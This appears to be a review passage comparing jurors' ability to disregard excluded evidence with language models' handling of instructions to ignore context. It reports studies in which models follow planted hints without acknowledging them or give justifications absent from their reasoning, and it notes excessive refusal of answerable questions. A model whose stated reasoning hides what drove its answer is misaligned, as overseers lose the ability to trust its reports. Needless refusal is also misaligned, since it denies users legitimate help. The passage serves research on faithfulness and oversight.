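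The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Mann and colleagues measured how the probability of a forbidden word changes with the text that follows the order, while Ramnauth and Scassellati compared forbidding a concept with requesting it and with not mentioning it. Both fit the view that naming a concept activates it and that forbidding it does not fully remove that activation. Neither shows that a model ignores a concept better when the prompt mentions it without forbidding it. Models therefore show a weak form of rebound, but the strong form that Wegner found in people has not been shown to occur in models generally.

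### Firm orders and reactance

In 1977, Sharon Wolf and David Montgomery tested whether a firmer order makes jurors less likely to obey. In their mock trial, the judge excluded a police officer's testimony and, for some jurors, added a strong admonition to disregard it. According to Sklansky's summary, jurors ignored the testimony only when they did not receive the admonition. Wilson and colleagues add that the firmly admonished jurors reported a greater desire to consider the testimony. That reported desire favours reactance over rebound, because it concerns what the jurors wanted to use rather than what came to mind.

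Sklansky objects that the judge's reason was bizarre. The judge excluded testimony about a stakeout because the stakeout "did not legally extend to" what the officer had observed about the defendant. Jurors may resist a firm order that makes no sense to them without resisting firm orders in general. The experiment provides suggestive evidence of reactance in people, but not enough to show that judges should avoid strong language.

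Reactance in models is largely untested. A model has no freedom to defend in the ordinary sense, but researchers could still test whether firmer wording makes it use an excluded item more. Neither study of forbidden concepts varied how firm the order was. The trading backtests by Li, Wang and Ma gave only very weak evidence that a forceful warning did worse than a milder one, and models almost always obeyed Jeripity Venkata's strict order to use only the supplied document.

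### What an objection tells the jury

Wilson and colleagues suspected that the lawyer's objection might do harm before the judge gives any instruction. Most earlier experiments could not test this, because every juror who heard the disputed testimony also heard an objection.

In the first experiment, 225 students judged a man accused of arranging the murder of his pregnant lover. On videotape, he blurted out that he had tried to warn her, although he had earlier denied any contact with her for months. Some students then saw 30 seconds of static. The experimenter either said only that part of the tape was missing or reported the defence's objection and the judge's ruling.

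| What participants heard | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| No incriminating testimony | 16% |
| Testimony without interruption | 42% |
| Testimony, then static | 24% |
| Testimony, objection upheld, instruction to disregard | 22% |
| Testimony, objection overruled | 51% |

The instruction closed about 77% of the gap between students who heard the testimony without interruption and those who never heard it, so it did not backfire. The possible backfire is the rise from 42% to 51% when the judge overruled the objection, but with 45 students in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

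The second experiment used a *Law & Order* episode and 309 students. The conviction rate was 55% with no objection and 63% with an overruled objection, again not a significant difference. Combining the two experiments gives a rise of about 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points.

In both experiments, the researchers found significantly more convictions after an overruled objection than after static. They conclude that jurors take an objection as a sign that the testimony is important. But the difference could have arisen because the static distracted people. In the second experiment, only 22% of the students who saw static named the defendant as the most influential witness, compared with 39% of those who saw no interruption and 37% of those who heard an objection. If the objection had made the defendant's testimony seem more important, more students should have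 named him after an objection than after no interruption.

The judge's ruling could also explain some of the effect, because jurors may trust evidence more after hearing a judge allow it. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the objection from that of the ruling.

Other experiments, including those that Steblay and colleagues pooled, do suggest that jurors give extra weight to evidence admitted over an objection. *Effects of Inadmissible Testimony Objections and Rulings on Jury Decisions* (Reinard and Reynolds, 1978) reports an experiment with 63 students in which, according to Sklansky, sensational testimony biased verdicts only if a lawyer objected to it or the judge excluded it. The sample was small, but the pooled result makes it likely that a failed objection can draw jurors towards the evidence. Trial manuals already advise lawyers to object sparingly,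 partly because the judge may overrule them.

A model could treat an order to ignore something as a signal that it matters. The results for the hardship stories in *The Paradox of Robustness* showed no sign of this, but the stories had almost no influence to magnify. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning to graders, which failed but did not clearly backfire. A better test would use an item that does influence the model and say in some prompts that one party had asked to have it removed. So far, signalling is reasonably well supported only in people.

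### Overcorrection and excessive abstention

Sommers and Kassin gave mock jurors a trial summary that mentioned an incriminating wiretap. Among jurors who enjoyed thinking hard, those who read that the judge had excluded the wiretap as unreliable overcorrected, and thought the defendant less likely to be guilty than similar jurors who never read about it. Those who read instead that the judge had excluded it for violating due process still counted it against the defendant.

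Sommers and Kassin think these jurors tried to cancel the wiretap's influence and adjusted too far. The jurors might instead have reasoned that a prosecutor who relies on a poor recording must have a weak case, which would make their lower estimates a reasonable inference. Another study in Sklansky's list, by Jonathan Freedman and colleagues in 1998, found that pretrial publicity did not raise convictions, but publicity with an admonition slightly lowered them. These results suggest that people can overcorrect, but do not prove that they often do.

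The closest result for a model comes from *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved away from a withdrawn statement. However, the prompt corrected the statement without telling the model to ignore it.

A more common failure is excessive abstention, which may be a counterpart to overcorrection. GPT-4o, for example, refused most of the answerable questions in *RefusalBench*. Like a juror who overcorrects, a model that refuses too much may make one kind of error by avoiding another too strongly, and so fail to give the permitted evidence its proper weight.

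However, a juror who overcorrects for evidence of guilt moves towards acquittal, whereas a model that abstains does not move towards any other answer. The model may also have had nothing to correct, because it can refuse an answerable question even when nothing outside the documents has influenced it.

In a criminal trial, overcaution and overcorrection can look the same, because a juror who is unsure has to acquit. Researchers could tell them apart by having the judge exclude evidence that favours the defendant. Compared with a juror who never heard the evidence, an overcautious juror would still be more likely to acquit, while one who overcorrected would be more likely to convict.

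## Whether stated reasons show that excluded evidence was not used

Courts and language model users rarely test experimentally whether excluded information affected a decision. A judge asks prospective jurors whether they can put aside what they have heard about a case, and a user reads a model's written reasoning for any mention of the excluded information. Both checks assume that an account of a judgment reveals what caused it.

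### Asking jurors whether they can be impartial

American courts question prospective jurors before a trial, in a process called voir dire. If someone has read about the case or has an opinion on it, the judge usually asks whether they can still be fair and impartial. Plaintiff Magazine describes a study of real trials in which jurors' own assessments of their bias were the best predictor of whether the judge removed them for cause.

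In *The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias*, Robertson, Yokum and Palmer tested whether jurors' statements about their own impartiality are reliable. Half of the mock jurors read an inadmissible article very hostile to the defendant, and the other half read an irrelevant one. Everyone then answered questions about their impartiality, watched a 32-minute video of a medical malpractice trial, and reached a verdict alone. The hostile article led to more verdicts against the defendant and higher damages, although the vast majority of participants had denied that they were biased.

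Many of those denials may have been true, because an article can change some people's verdicts without affecting everyone's. But people who read the hostile article were no more likely to admit bias than people who read the irrelevant one, and those who admitted bias were no more likely to find the defendant liable than those who denied it. When the researchers removed everyone who admitted bias, the hostile article still raised damages substantially.

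Experiments on criminal cases give similar results. In a 1975 experiment described in The Jury Expert, people who had seen hostile publicity but said they could be fair convicted more often than people who had not seen it. Kerr, Kramer and colleagues (1991), in *On the Effectiveness of Voir Dire in Criminal Cases*, found that mock jurors who admitted that publicity might be hard to disregard were no more likely to convict than the rest. They also found that the jurors whom experienced judges and lawyers would have removed were no more biased than those they would have kept.

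Robertson and colleagues asked people whether the article would bias other jurors. Participants readily said it would, but insisted that it had not affected them. People who had read the irrelevant article also suspected others of bias more than they suspected themselves, so screening jurors with this question could exclude many of them without identifying the biased ones.

In these experiments, people predicted their own impartiality before the trial. The jurors in the liquor store trial gave their accounts afterwards, when having an actual decision to explain might have helped, but they still misjudged which evidence had influenced them.

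### How people explain their own judgments

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

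In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent. Such pairs raised the frequency of the related answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answer. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

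Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a judgment by looking for a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would. Their explanations are therefore accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. In one study they describe, students estimated how people would behave on average after learning how one person had behaved. The students said they had relied moderately on that person's behaviour, whether it had strongly influenced their estimates or had no effect at all.

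The researchers looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their results do not show how often people misreport causes in general. A struck confession is noticeable and a plausible reason to convict, so a juror who says it mattered may often be right. But a juror may sincerely cite other testimony as the reason for a verdict when the confession has changed how they understood that testimony.

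### Planting a hint in a question

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints. One hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list of options. The other five added text. The table shows how often the models' reasoning acknowledged that text when their answers changed to match the hint.

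| What the added text told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in a previous conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not clearly higher for larger models.

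These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's main method had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Another method, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor said", raised the overall rate to 82.6% and the rate for the professor's opinion to 97.3%. The wording of the hints probably matters too. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers used less explicit hints and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's rate in Young's experiment was 74.8%.

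Each model answered each version only once, so some answers may have switched to the hinted option by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge. Young also did not tell the models to ignore the hints, so the experiment tests whether written reasoning reliably records influences, not whether models obey a context restriction. The forecasting test by Li and colleagues did prohibit the use of later information, and almost all the reasoning showed no sign of it, even though the forecasts still benefited from it.

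A user who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who also sees the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and final answers from the same runs for words related to the hint. Among cases where a model gave the hinted answer, these words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4%, in both places in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the final answer in 0.5%.

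Much of this gap is probably not concealment. Young found that many final answers were a single letter, which is reasonable for a multiple-choice question. A few cases were more troubling. In one, a question about catheter problems in diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported one option. Its final answer was instead the hinted option, with an explanation about dilute urine that appeared nowhere in the reasoning.

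### Nudged reasoning

A hint can also influence an answer without leaving any obviously false step in the reasoning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues studied how this happens in a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (*Thought Branches*, 2025). They asked it each question 100 times with a professor's wrong answer in the prompt and 100 times without. On 40 questions, the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each of these, they picked one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

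They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of that reasoning, and had it continue to an answer. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time. As they included more of the original reasoning, the model became more likely to reach the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

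Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen reasoning that ended in the hinted answer. It is more informative that the rate rose gradually. If the model had reasoned normally and then switched to the professor's answer at the end, the rate should have stayed low until the last few sentences. Macar and colleagues call the pattern "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly changes many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider a step. Across all the reasoning they collected, the word "Wait", which often appears when the model reconsiders a step, was 30% less frequent when the prompt contained a hint.

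The researchers see this as real but biased reasoning rather than a false justification for an answer the model had already chosen. DeepSeek-R1's explanation about dilute urine looks more like a false justification, so both probably occur. Biased reasoning is harder for a reader to catch, because every sentence may be defensible and the bias may lie in what the model did not check.

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Models' reasoning in such tests almost never mentions race or gender, so an employer who read it would usually see only ordinary considerations, such as whether the candidate is overqualified. But some of these considerations came up more often with some names than with others. On average, these differences statistically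 accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and white men, although the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

### Influence that the model acknowledges

DeepSeek-R1 was one of the models in Young's experiments that most often mentioned the hints they had used. When a hint changed its choice, its final answer mentioned the hint 72.5% of the time. Yet when the prompt included the professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 gave the professor's wrong answer to 328 of the 498 questions (66%). Without a hint, it answered about 87% of the questions correctly, so it could have chosen those wrong options at most about 13% of the time. The hint must therefore have caused most of the 328 errors.

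Openness still helps, because a user who reads that the model deferred to a professor can discount the answer. But if a lender tells a model to ignore a hardship story, an honest statement that the story affected the decision isn't enough. And openness doesn't help if the answer goes straight into an automated system and nobody reads the explanation.

### Evidence that a model lists and then overrules

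A verdict may not rest on the permitted evidence even when the stated reasoning carefully lists it, as results in *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) suggest. Xu had models check claims against supplied evidence and decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about long use of N-95 masks by people with lung disease. The dataset labelled the evidence as conflicting, but a panel of three models ruled that it refuted the claim, with an average confidence of 96%.

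Xu then tested four newer models on 150 claims with conflicting evidence. The prompt explained in detail when to answer "conflicting" and gave three worked examples, but the models still chose a side on 21% to 48% of the claims.

In another version, the models first had to list the evidence on each side. GPT-5.6 Terra then chose a side on 27 of the claims, and for 18 of those it had listed evidence pointing the other way. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side on 33, and had listed opposing evidence for 23 of them. Without the lists, the models had chosen a side on 44 and 45 claims, respectively, so writing out the evidence seems to have helped somewhat.

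Overruling evidence is not always a mistake, since a judge may list two weak points for the defence and reasonably find that they do not outweigh the rest. Whether the models made errors here depends on the dataset's labels, which Xu did not have people independently confirm. All the evidence was permitted, so the models could have failed by giving some of it too little weight, but not by using excluded evidence. For either kind of failure, a list shows only that the model processed the evidence, not how much each item contributed to the verdict.

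### Comparing answers with and without the item

If a model writes that it relied on an excluded item, the user has good reason to reject the answer, but reasoning that never mentions the item is only weak evidence that the model did not use it. An audit therefore has to compare the model's answers with and without the item, and repeat each version often enough to separate the item's effect from chance.

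The number of repetitions depends on the size of the effect. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, each version needs roughly

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

runs, where p is the share of "yes" answers and d is the difference to detect. Suppose a model approves a borderline loan application half the time. Detecting a change of 30 percentage points takes about 44 runs with the hardship story and 44 without it. A change of 10 points takes about 400 of each. The lender could instead spread those 800 runs over hundreds of applicants, but this would measure the average effect and not identify the applicants whose decisions changed.

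An audit has to generate new reasoning for every run. It cannot simply use the probability that the model assigns to its verdict, because the model has already settled the verdict in its written reasoning by then. Xu examined these probabilities in 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b and found that the median for the chosen verdict was 1.000. "Conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely next tokens in any of the 57 cases where the model had wrongly chosen a side.

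Reading the reasoning is much cheaper. Young paid $48.99, or about half a cent per case, to have Claude Sonnet 4 judge all 10,276 cases. Producing the answers took 41,832 runs because every model answered each question seven times. Tracing how an influence builds up takes far more computation. With 100 continuations after each sentence, a 50-sentence piece of reasoning requires 5,000 continuations. Macar and colleagues name this computation as the main limitation of their method and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works.

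Such an audit also cannot take away what a model learned in training, and a court cannot run one on a particular jury's verdict.

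## Better instructions, explanations and deliberation

If excluded information cannot be removed from a juror's memory or from a model's weights or context, courts and developers can still change what they say about it, when they say it, and whether several jurors or models discuss the answer.

### Explaining the ruling

In 1995, the psychologist Kerri Pickel tested whether jurors are more likely to ignore evidence if the judge explains the legal basis for excluding it. College students listened to a recording of a theft trial in which a witness gave evidence that helped the prosecution, and the defence objected to it. The judge allowed the evidence, excluded it, or excluded it and explained the legal basis. Another group never heard the evidence. In one experiment the evidence was hearsay, and in another it was an earlier conviction.

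The explanation did not help with the hearsay, and it backfired with the earlier conviction. A third experiment suggested that students already had different views about how fair it was to use each kind of evidence. A student who thinks a criminal record is fair evidence may learn from the explanation only that this view differs from the law.

Other results suggest that the content of the explanation matters. Hougham (2011), in *Judicial Instructions and the Juror's Ability to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, notes that the meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues found that inadmissible evidence had less influence when the judge explained why it was unreliable, though only three studies tested this. Kassin and Sommers found the same for an unreliable recording, but the constitutional reason that Engel and colleagues tested worked no better than a plain order. An explanation seems to help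 if it makes the evidence less believable, or perhaps if it describes what would go wrong without the rule, as in Dietvorst and Simonsohn's study, but merely citing the rule does little.

No published experiment appears to have given a model the same excluded item with different reasons for ignoring it, so it is unclear whether this carries over to models. A reason could help a model by showing how far the restriction extends, apart from any persuasive effect. For example, telling a model that its forecast is a test of foresight gives it more grounds to leave out indirect signs of the result as well as the result itself.

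### Raising suspicion about the evidence

Steven Fein, Allison McCloskey and Thomas Tomlinson reported in 1997 that jurors could disregard inadmissible hearsay if they had a reason to distrust the people who introduced it. As Hougham describes the experiment, the defence lawyer objected that the prosecutor had deliberately drawn out an inadmissible answer. The judge then told jurors to disregard the answer, and added that lawyers sometimes introduce such evidence to manipulate the jury. These jurors reached verdicts similar to those of jurors who had never heard the hearsay. In a related study, the researchers got a similar result with hostile news coverage when the defence lawyer questioned the press's motives.

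The remedy is harder to use in a real court. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a judge who questioned one side's motives would give that side grounds for appeal. A lawyer could question them instead, but the hearsay experiment did not test the lawyer's objection without the judge's remark.

The suspicious jurors also thought the hearsay was less likely to be true, so they had less to ignore. That is a good result when the evidence is doubtful, but to work on a clear confession recorded by an illegal wiretap, the same method would have to make jurors doubt something true.

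Hougham's own experiment shows that suspicion can also spread to permitted evidence. The participants were 241 people whom a New York court had called for jury service and then dismissed. They read about a murder trial in which an expert matched a hair from under the victim's fingernail to the defendant. Before reading about the trial, some read a general warning that they might have to disregard evidence, and others read a warning that lawyers might use such evidence to manipulate them.

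Neither warning changed verdicts significantly, though the case was weak and 69% of participants acquitted. The warning about manipulation made participants trust the prosecutor less and find the rest of the evidence less convincing, but it did not lower their opinion of the hair expert. It may have worked better when participants also had a reason to doubt the hair. Among those who read this warning, 3 of 16 named the hair as one of the two strongest pieces of evidence when the judge had excluded it after an objection that hair matching was unreliable, compared with 9 of 16 when the judge had excluded it for breaking a pretrial ruling.

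Suspicion seems to affect models much as it affects jurors. Shah, Kakade and Patel tested a warning about an incomplete record. It helped three leading models but also brought back false alarms, much as Hougham's warning made people doubt evidence they were allowed to use. Like jurors, models gain nothing from suspicion when the excluded information is correct. For example, a developer who told a model that its correct knowledge of an election might be wrong would be misleading it.

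### Four remedies in one experiment

Sandberg and colleagues tested suspicion together with three other remedies in their bar fight case, where the excluded evidence was an old conviction. Everyone in the first study read an instruction to disregard it, and some also received one or more of these remedies:

- Suspicion: the defence lawyer asked why the prosecution would bring up an old conviction, and suggested that it had a weak case.
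- Explanation: the judge said that the rules treat old convictions as less relevant than recent ones.
- Commitment: participants committed before the trial to disregarding any inadmissible evidence.
- Advice: participants suggested how future jurors could disregard such evidence.

The idea of commitment comes partly from research on car salespeople, who found that once customers had agreed to buy a car, they often still bought it after the price rose.

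The study had a factorial design, so the researchers tested every combination of the four remedies. Each remedy could be present or absent, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 groups. With 322 participants, each group had only about 20 people. But half the groups received any given remedy, so the researchers could compare about 160 people who received it with about 160 who did not.

None of the four remedies had a detectable effect by itself. The researchers tested 15 effects, and only the interaction of all four remedies was statistically significant (p = 0.03). They concluded that the remedies work in combination.

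That conclusion does not follow from the result. The analysis scored each remedy as +1 if participants received it and −1 if they did not, and the interaction is the product of the four scores:

x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄

This product is +1 for participants who received all four remedies, two of them or none. The significant result therefore means that participants who received an even number of remedies acquitted more often than those who received an odd number, by roughly 54% to 42%. No theory of jury behaviour predicts this. With 15 tests, there is a better than even chance that at least one will look significant even if the remedies have no effect.

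The paper also reports that acquittals rose from 48.2% with no remedies to 60.0% with all four. But its coefficients imply about 54% with no remedies, and 48.2% appears to be the average across all 16 groups. In groups of 20, the difference between 54% and 60% is about one person.

The second study compared the full package with ordinary practice in a new sample of 624 people.

| What participants read | Guilty verdicts |
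|---|---|
| No old conviction | 43.5% |
| Old conviction, no objection | 44.7% |
| Old conviction, instruction to disregard | 46.5% |
| Old conviction, instruction and all four remedies | 37.2% |

The package lowered convictions by 9 percentage points compared with the instruction alone, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction (p = 0.049, or 0.098 in the usual two-tailed test). A one-tailed test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance, but the evidence for an effect is weak.

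It is also doubtful that the package helped anyone disregard the defendant's earlier conviction, because that conviction had no detectable influence. Participants who received the package found the defendant guilty less often than people who never read about the earlier conviction. But they had also read a defence lawyer's argument that the prosecution's case was weak, which is a reason to acquit whether or not the defendant has a record. Giving the package to people who never learned of the earlier conviction would have shown how much of the drop came from this argument.

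A factorial experiment would be much easier to run on a model, since a researcher can give it each of the 16 prompts hundreds of times. Commitment seems worth including as a factor, because most of the models that Jeripity Venkata tested held more firmly to an answer they had given in an earlier turn. A model that first agrees to a restriction might therefore be more likely to keep to it, but this is untested.

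### Ten ways to tell a model to follow a document

*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared ten wordings of an instruction to answer from a passage. Some were direct, such as "Only use the context to answer" or "Ignore what you know". Others asked the model to role-play, to answer "within this fictional world", or to treat the passage as a test with deliberately invented facts.

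The passages made false claims, such as that the BBC develops macOS. For each of three small open models, the researchers kept only the passages whose claims the model did not repeat when given no instruction. They then placed each wording after the passage and asked for a one-word answer. The table shows how often the models gave the passage's answer, and how the best wording did on questions that required a further step, such as which country the developer of macOS is based in.

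| Model | Worst wording | Best wording | Best wording, further-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 96% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 69% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66% | 99% | 44% |

The wording of an instruction clearly matters for these models, but no ranking of instructions held for all of them. "Answer the question based on the context" ranked fifth for Llama and last for Gemma. Some of the effect may be unrelated to the words' meaning, since random text in the same place changed Llama's answer 29% of the time.

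The best wordings also did worse on real web pages in which the researchers had replaced one name. They succeeded on 74% of these pages with Llama, 39% with Mistral and 54% with Gemma. The rest of each page still described the original person or thing, and sometimes named it.

Asking for a single-word answer, with the prompt otherwise unchanged, raised the success rate from 88.5% to 96.1% on one model and from 80.6% to 99.4% on Gemma. When Gemma could write more, it sometimes gave the passage's answer and then added "Please note that this is incorrect in reality". The researchers counted these responses as failures.

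Part of the improvement is therefore in the score alone. A model with no room to add a correction may rely on its own knowledge just as much, so leaving the correction out is a form of surface compliance. The correction may even be useful to a user, although it breaks a strict instruction to use only the passage.

In other cases, the shorter format changed the answer itself. One passage placed Paris in Asia. When told to ignore its prior knowledge, Mistral answered "Asia" if limited to one word but "Europe" if it could write freely. The one-word format is therefore better for a program that needs a single value from the document.

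The further-step questions are a better test of whether a model has put its own knowledge aside. If a model answers as though the BBC develops macOS, it should also place the developer in the United Kingdom. With the wording that worked best for it, Gemma almost always gave the passage's answer to the direct question, but it gave the matching answer to fewer than half of the further-step questions. For example, it still placed the developer of macOS in the United States. The gap is large, though the two rates are not strictly comparable because the further-step questions covered only 20 passages per model.

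These models are small and old, and the researchers chose passages that the models resisted. Current commercial models have less room for improvement, since the ones Jeripity Venkata tested almost always followed a single false sentence when given a strict instruction.

Firmer instructions make some models more compliant and others less. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested whether models follow a rule in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, when a user's request conflicts with it. On the same 99 scenarios, average compliance rose from 78.3% with a simple rule to 93.2% with a stricter one that more explicitly rejected attempts to override it. With the strictest wording, average compliance fell to 85.0%. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%, while Qwen 3 235B improved from 70.6% to 82.0%. GPT-5.4 complied 98.4% of the time with the simple rule and 100% with the stricter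 one.

DeepSeek's drop resembles Wolf and Montgomery's finding that mock jurors resisted a strong admonition, but it is no evidence that a model resents instructions. The drop also concerns open conflicts between two instructions, and a model could follow the rule in all of them while excluded information still influenced its judgement.

### Warnings beforehand and reminders afterwards

Jurors usually learn that they must ignore something only after they have heard it. A warning beforehand might help them keep each piece of evidence separate until they know whether they may use it. In a 1992 study that Hougham describes, Yaacov Schul gave people eight pieces of information about a fictional person and told them afterwards which to ignore. People who received only a warning at the start did slightly worse than people with no warning. People did better when they received both the warning and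 a reminder partway through, which was an obviously bizarre description.

A 1987 study of jury instructions also supports repeating them. Hearing the definition of grand larceny only before or only after the testimony made no difference, but people who heard it both times responded differently from the rest. However, Angela Paglia and Regina Schuller found in 1998 that an instruction about hearsay had no more effect when given both after the testimony and at the end of the trial than when given at just one of those points. Their defendant had an alibi, so the prosecution's case may have been too weak for any instruction to matter.

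Early instructions about other matters can affect verdicts. Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman found in 1979 that mock jurors were less likely to convict when they were instructed on the burden of proof and reasonable doubt before the evidence rather than after it. But those instructions cover how to judge the whole case, and Hougham's general warning about inadmissible evidence had no such effect. New York and California include a sentence about stricken testimony in their recommended opening instructions. The evidence that this helps is weak, though it takes almost no effort.

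The theoretical case for warning a model early is stronger than for warning a juror early. Unlike a juror, who can reinterpret testimony in memory, a model does not revise its representations of earlier text, so only an instruction placed before a hardship story can change how the model represents it. Whether position matters in practice for excluded evidence remains to be tested. Dinh Ho and colleagues placed all their wordings after the passage.

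They did test whether models keep following an instruction. After a model had given the passage's answer, they asked the same question twice more without repeating the instruction. Llama gave the passage's answer again 81% of the time on the second asking and 97% on the third. Mistral did so 78% and 73% of the time, and Gemma 52% and 68%. The instruction was still in the context, so forgetting does not explain the lapses. The models may have treated the repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong.

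Repeating the restriction with every question is an obvious remedy, though this experiment did not include it. In tests by Asai and colleagues, a similar method helped: GPT-4o restated its knowledge cutoff before answering. Reminders therefore look promising for both jurors and models.

### Deliberation and panels of models

Jurors who deliberate have to defend their votes to others, who can object if someone relies on evidence the judge excluded. London and Nunez (2000), in *The effect of jury deliberations on jurors' propensity to disregard inadmissible evidence*, measured mock jurors' judgements before and after they deliberated. Inadmissible evidence biased the jurors much less after deliberation than before. In the first experiment, jurors who had deliberated disregarded incriminating evidence that the judge had excluded to protect due process, although jurors often choose to use such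 evidence. A second experiment with less incriminating evidence gave the same result. Deliberation seems to have improved the jurors' decisions, but they still misjudged how much the evidence had affected their verdicts.

Excluded evidence can also influence the discussion. Carretta and Moreland (1983), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Inadmissible Evidence*, had people judge a murder case before and after a group discussion. An inadmissible wiretap, whichever side it favoured, affected what participants thought of the defendant and how they behaved in the discussion. Unlike in the 1973 experiment by Sue, Smith and Caldwell, the effect did not depend on the strength of the prosecution's case. Carretta and Moreland still thought deliberation could help jurors control the bias, because some of the wiretap's effect came through the discussion.

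Deliberation is probably the best supported of these remedies for jurors, and real juries already use it. But it depends on some jurors being willing to object, and in research on pretrial publicity, mixed juries spread one kind of bias.

Panels of models can imitate deliberation. *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026) describes a committee in which each model answers a legal question, then answers it again after receiving its own earlier answer and reasons and the other members' opinions. A model in such a committee could point out that an argument relies on excluded evidence. But the models also read each other's arguments, so if an excluded confession has shaped one model's reading of the testimony, that reading can influence the others even when none of them mentions the confession.

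A simple vote avoids this problem, but it does not always help. If excluded evidence leads each of five models to the wrong answer in 26% of cases, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only about 11% of cases. If each model is instead wrong in 60% of cases, the majority is wrong in about 68%. Five copies of one model would probably gain much less, because they share the same weights and tend to go wrong on the same cases.

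Wu found that simulated jurors tended to stick to their early impressions, which suggests that discussion may not change their answers much. To test this, researchers would have to give one panel a case with an excluded confession and another panel the same case without the confession, then compare their answers before and after discussion. No published study of models appears to have done this, so the benefit London and Nunez found has been shown only in people.

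## Removing the evidence instead of asking that it be ignored

The surest way to stop evidence from influencing a verdict is to exclude it before the trial, so that the jury never hears it. If jurors hear it anyway, the judge can declare a mistrial, which ends the trial without a verdict and usually allows a new one with different jurors. But a new trial is slow and expensive, and witnesses have to testify again, so judges mostly reserve mistrials for serious errors.

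Someone still has to see the evidence to exclude it. In a jury trial this is the judge, who does not decide guilt, but in a bench trial the same judge does both.

Forensic laboratories have a harder problem, because examiners need some of the information that could bias them. A fingerprint examiner needs the suspect's print to make a comparison, but seeing it first may make a smudged print from the crime scene look more like a match. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found evidence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

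In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to a fingerprint from the investigation of the Madrid train bombings. An official inquiry found that circular reasoning contributed to the error. According to *Biased and Biasing*, this was one reason the FBI laboratory began to emphasize working in a fixed order more, from the evidence to the suspect.

Researchers call this approach linear sequential unmasking. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version, in which examiners see only information relevant to their task and start with the evidence itself. They then see the rest in an order based on how biasing, objective and relevant each item is. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's handwriting. Someone else has to know the whole file to decide what to release and when.

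A developer could use the same approach with a model that grades texts, by asking for a grade before revealing an earlier score. If the first grade is on record, anyone can check whether the model gives a different one after seeing the score.

### Passing the case to a fresh copy

A developer can also delete the excluded item before the model reads the prompt or, if the model has already read it, give a redacted version of the case to a fresh copy of the model. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared removing the item with telling the model to ignore it. They gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, and varied the person's race and gender. A blinded version omitted both and referred to the person as "they".

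The table shows the average distance, in log odds, between each model's answer and its answer to the blinded version. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no".

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender included, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Asked to answer as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
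| Given a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

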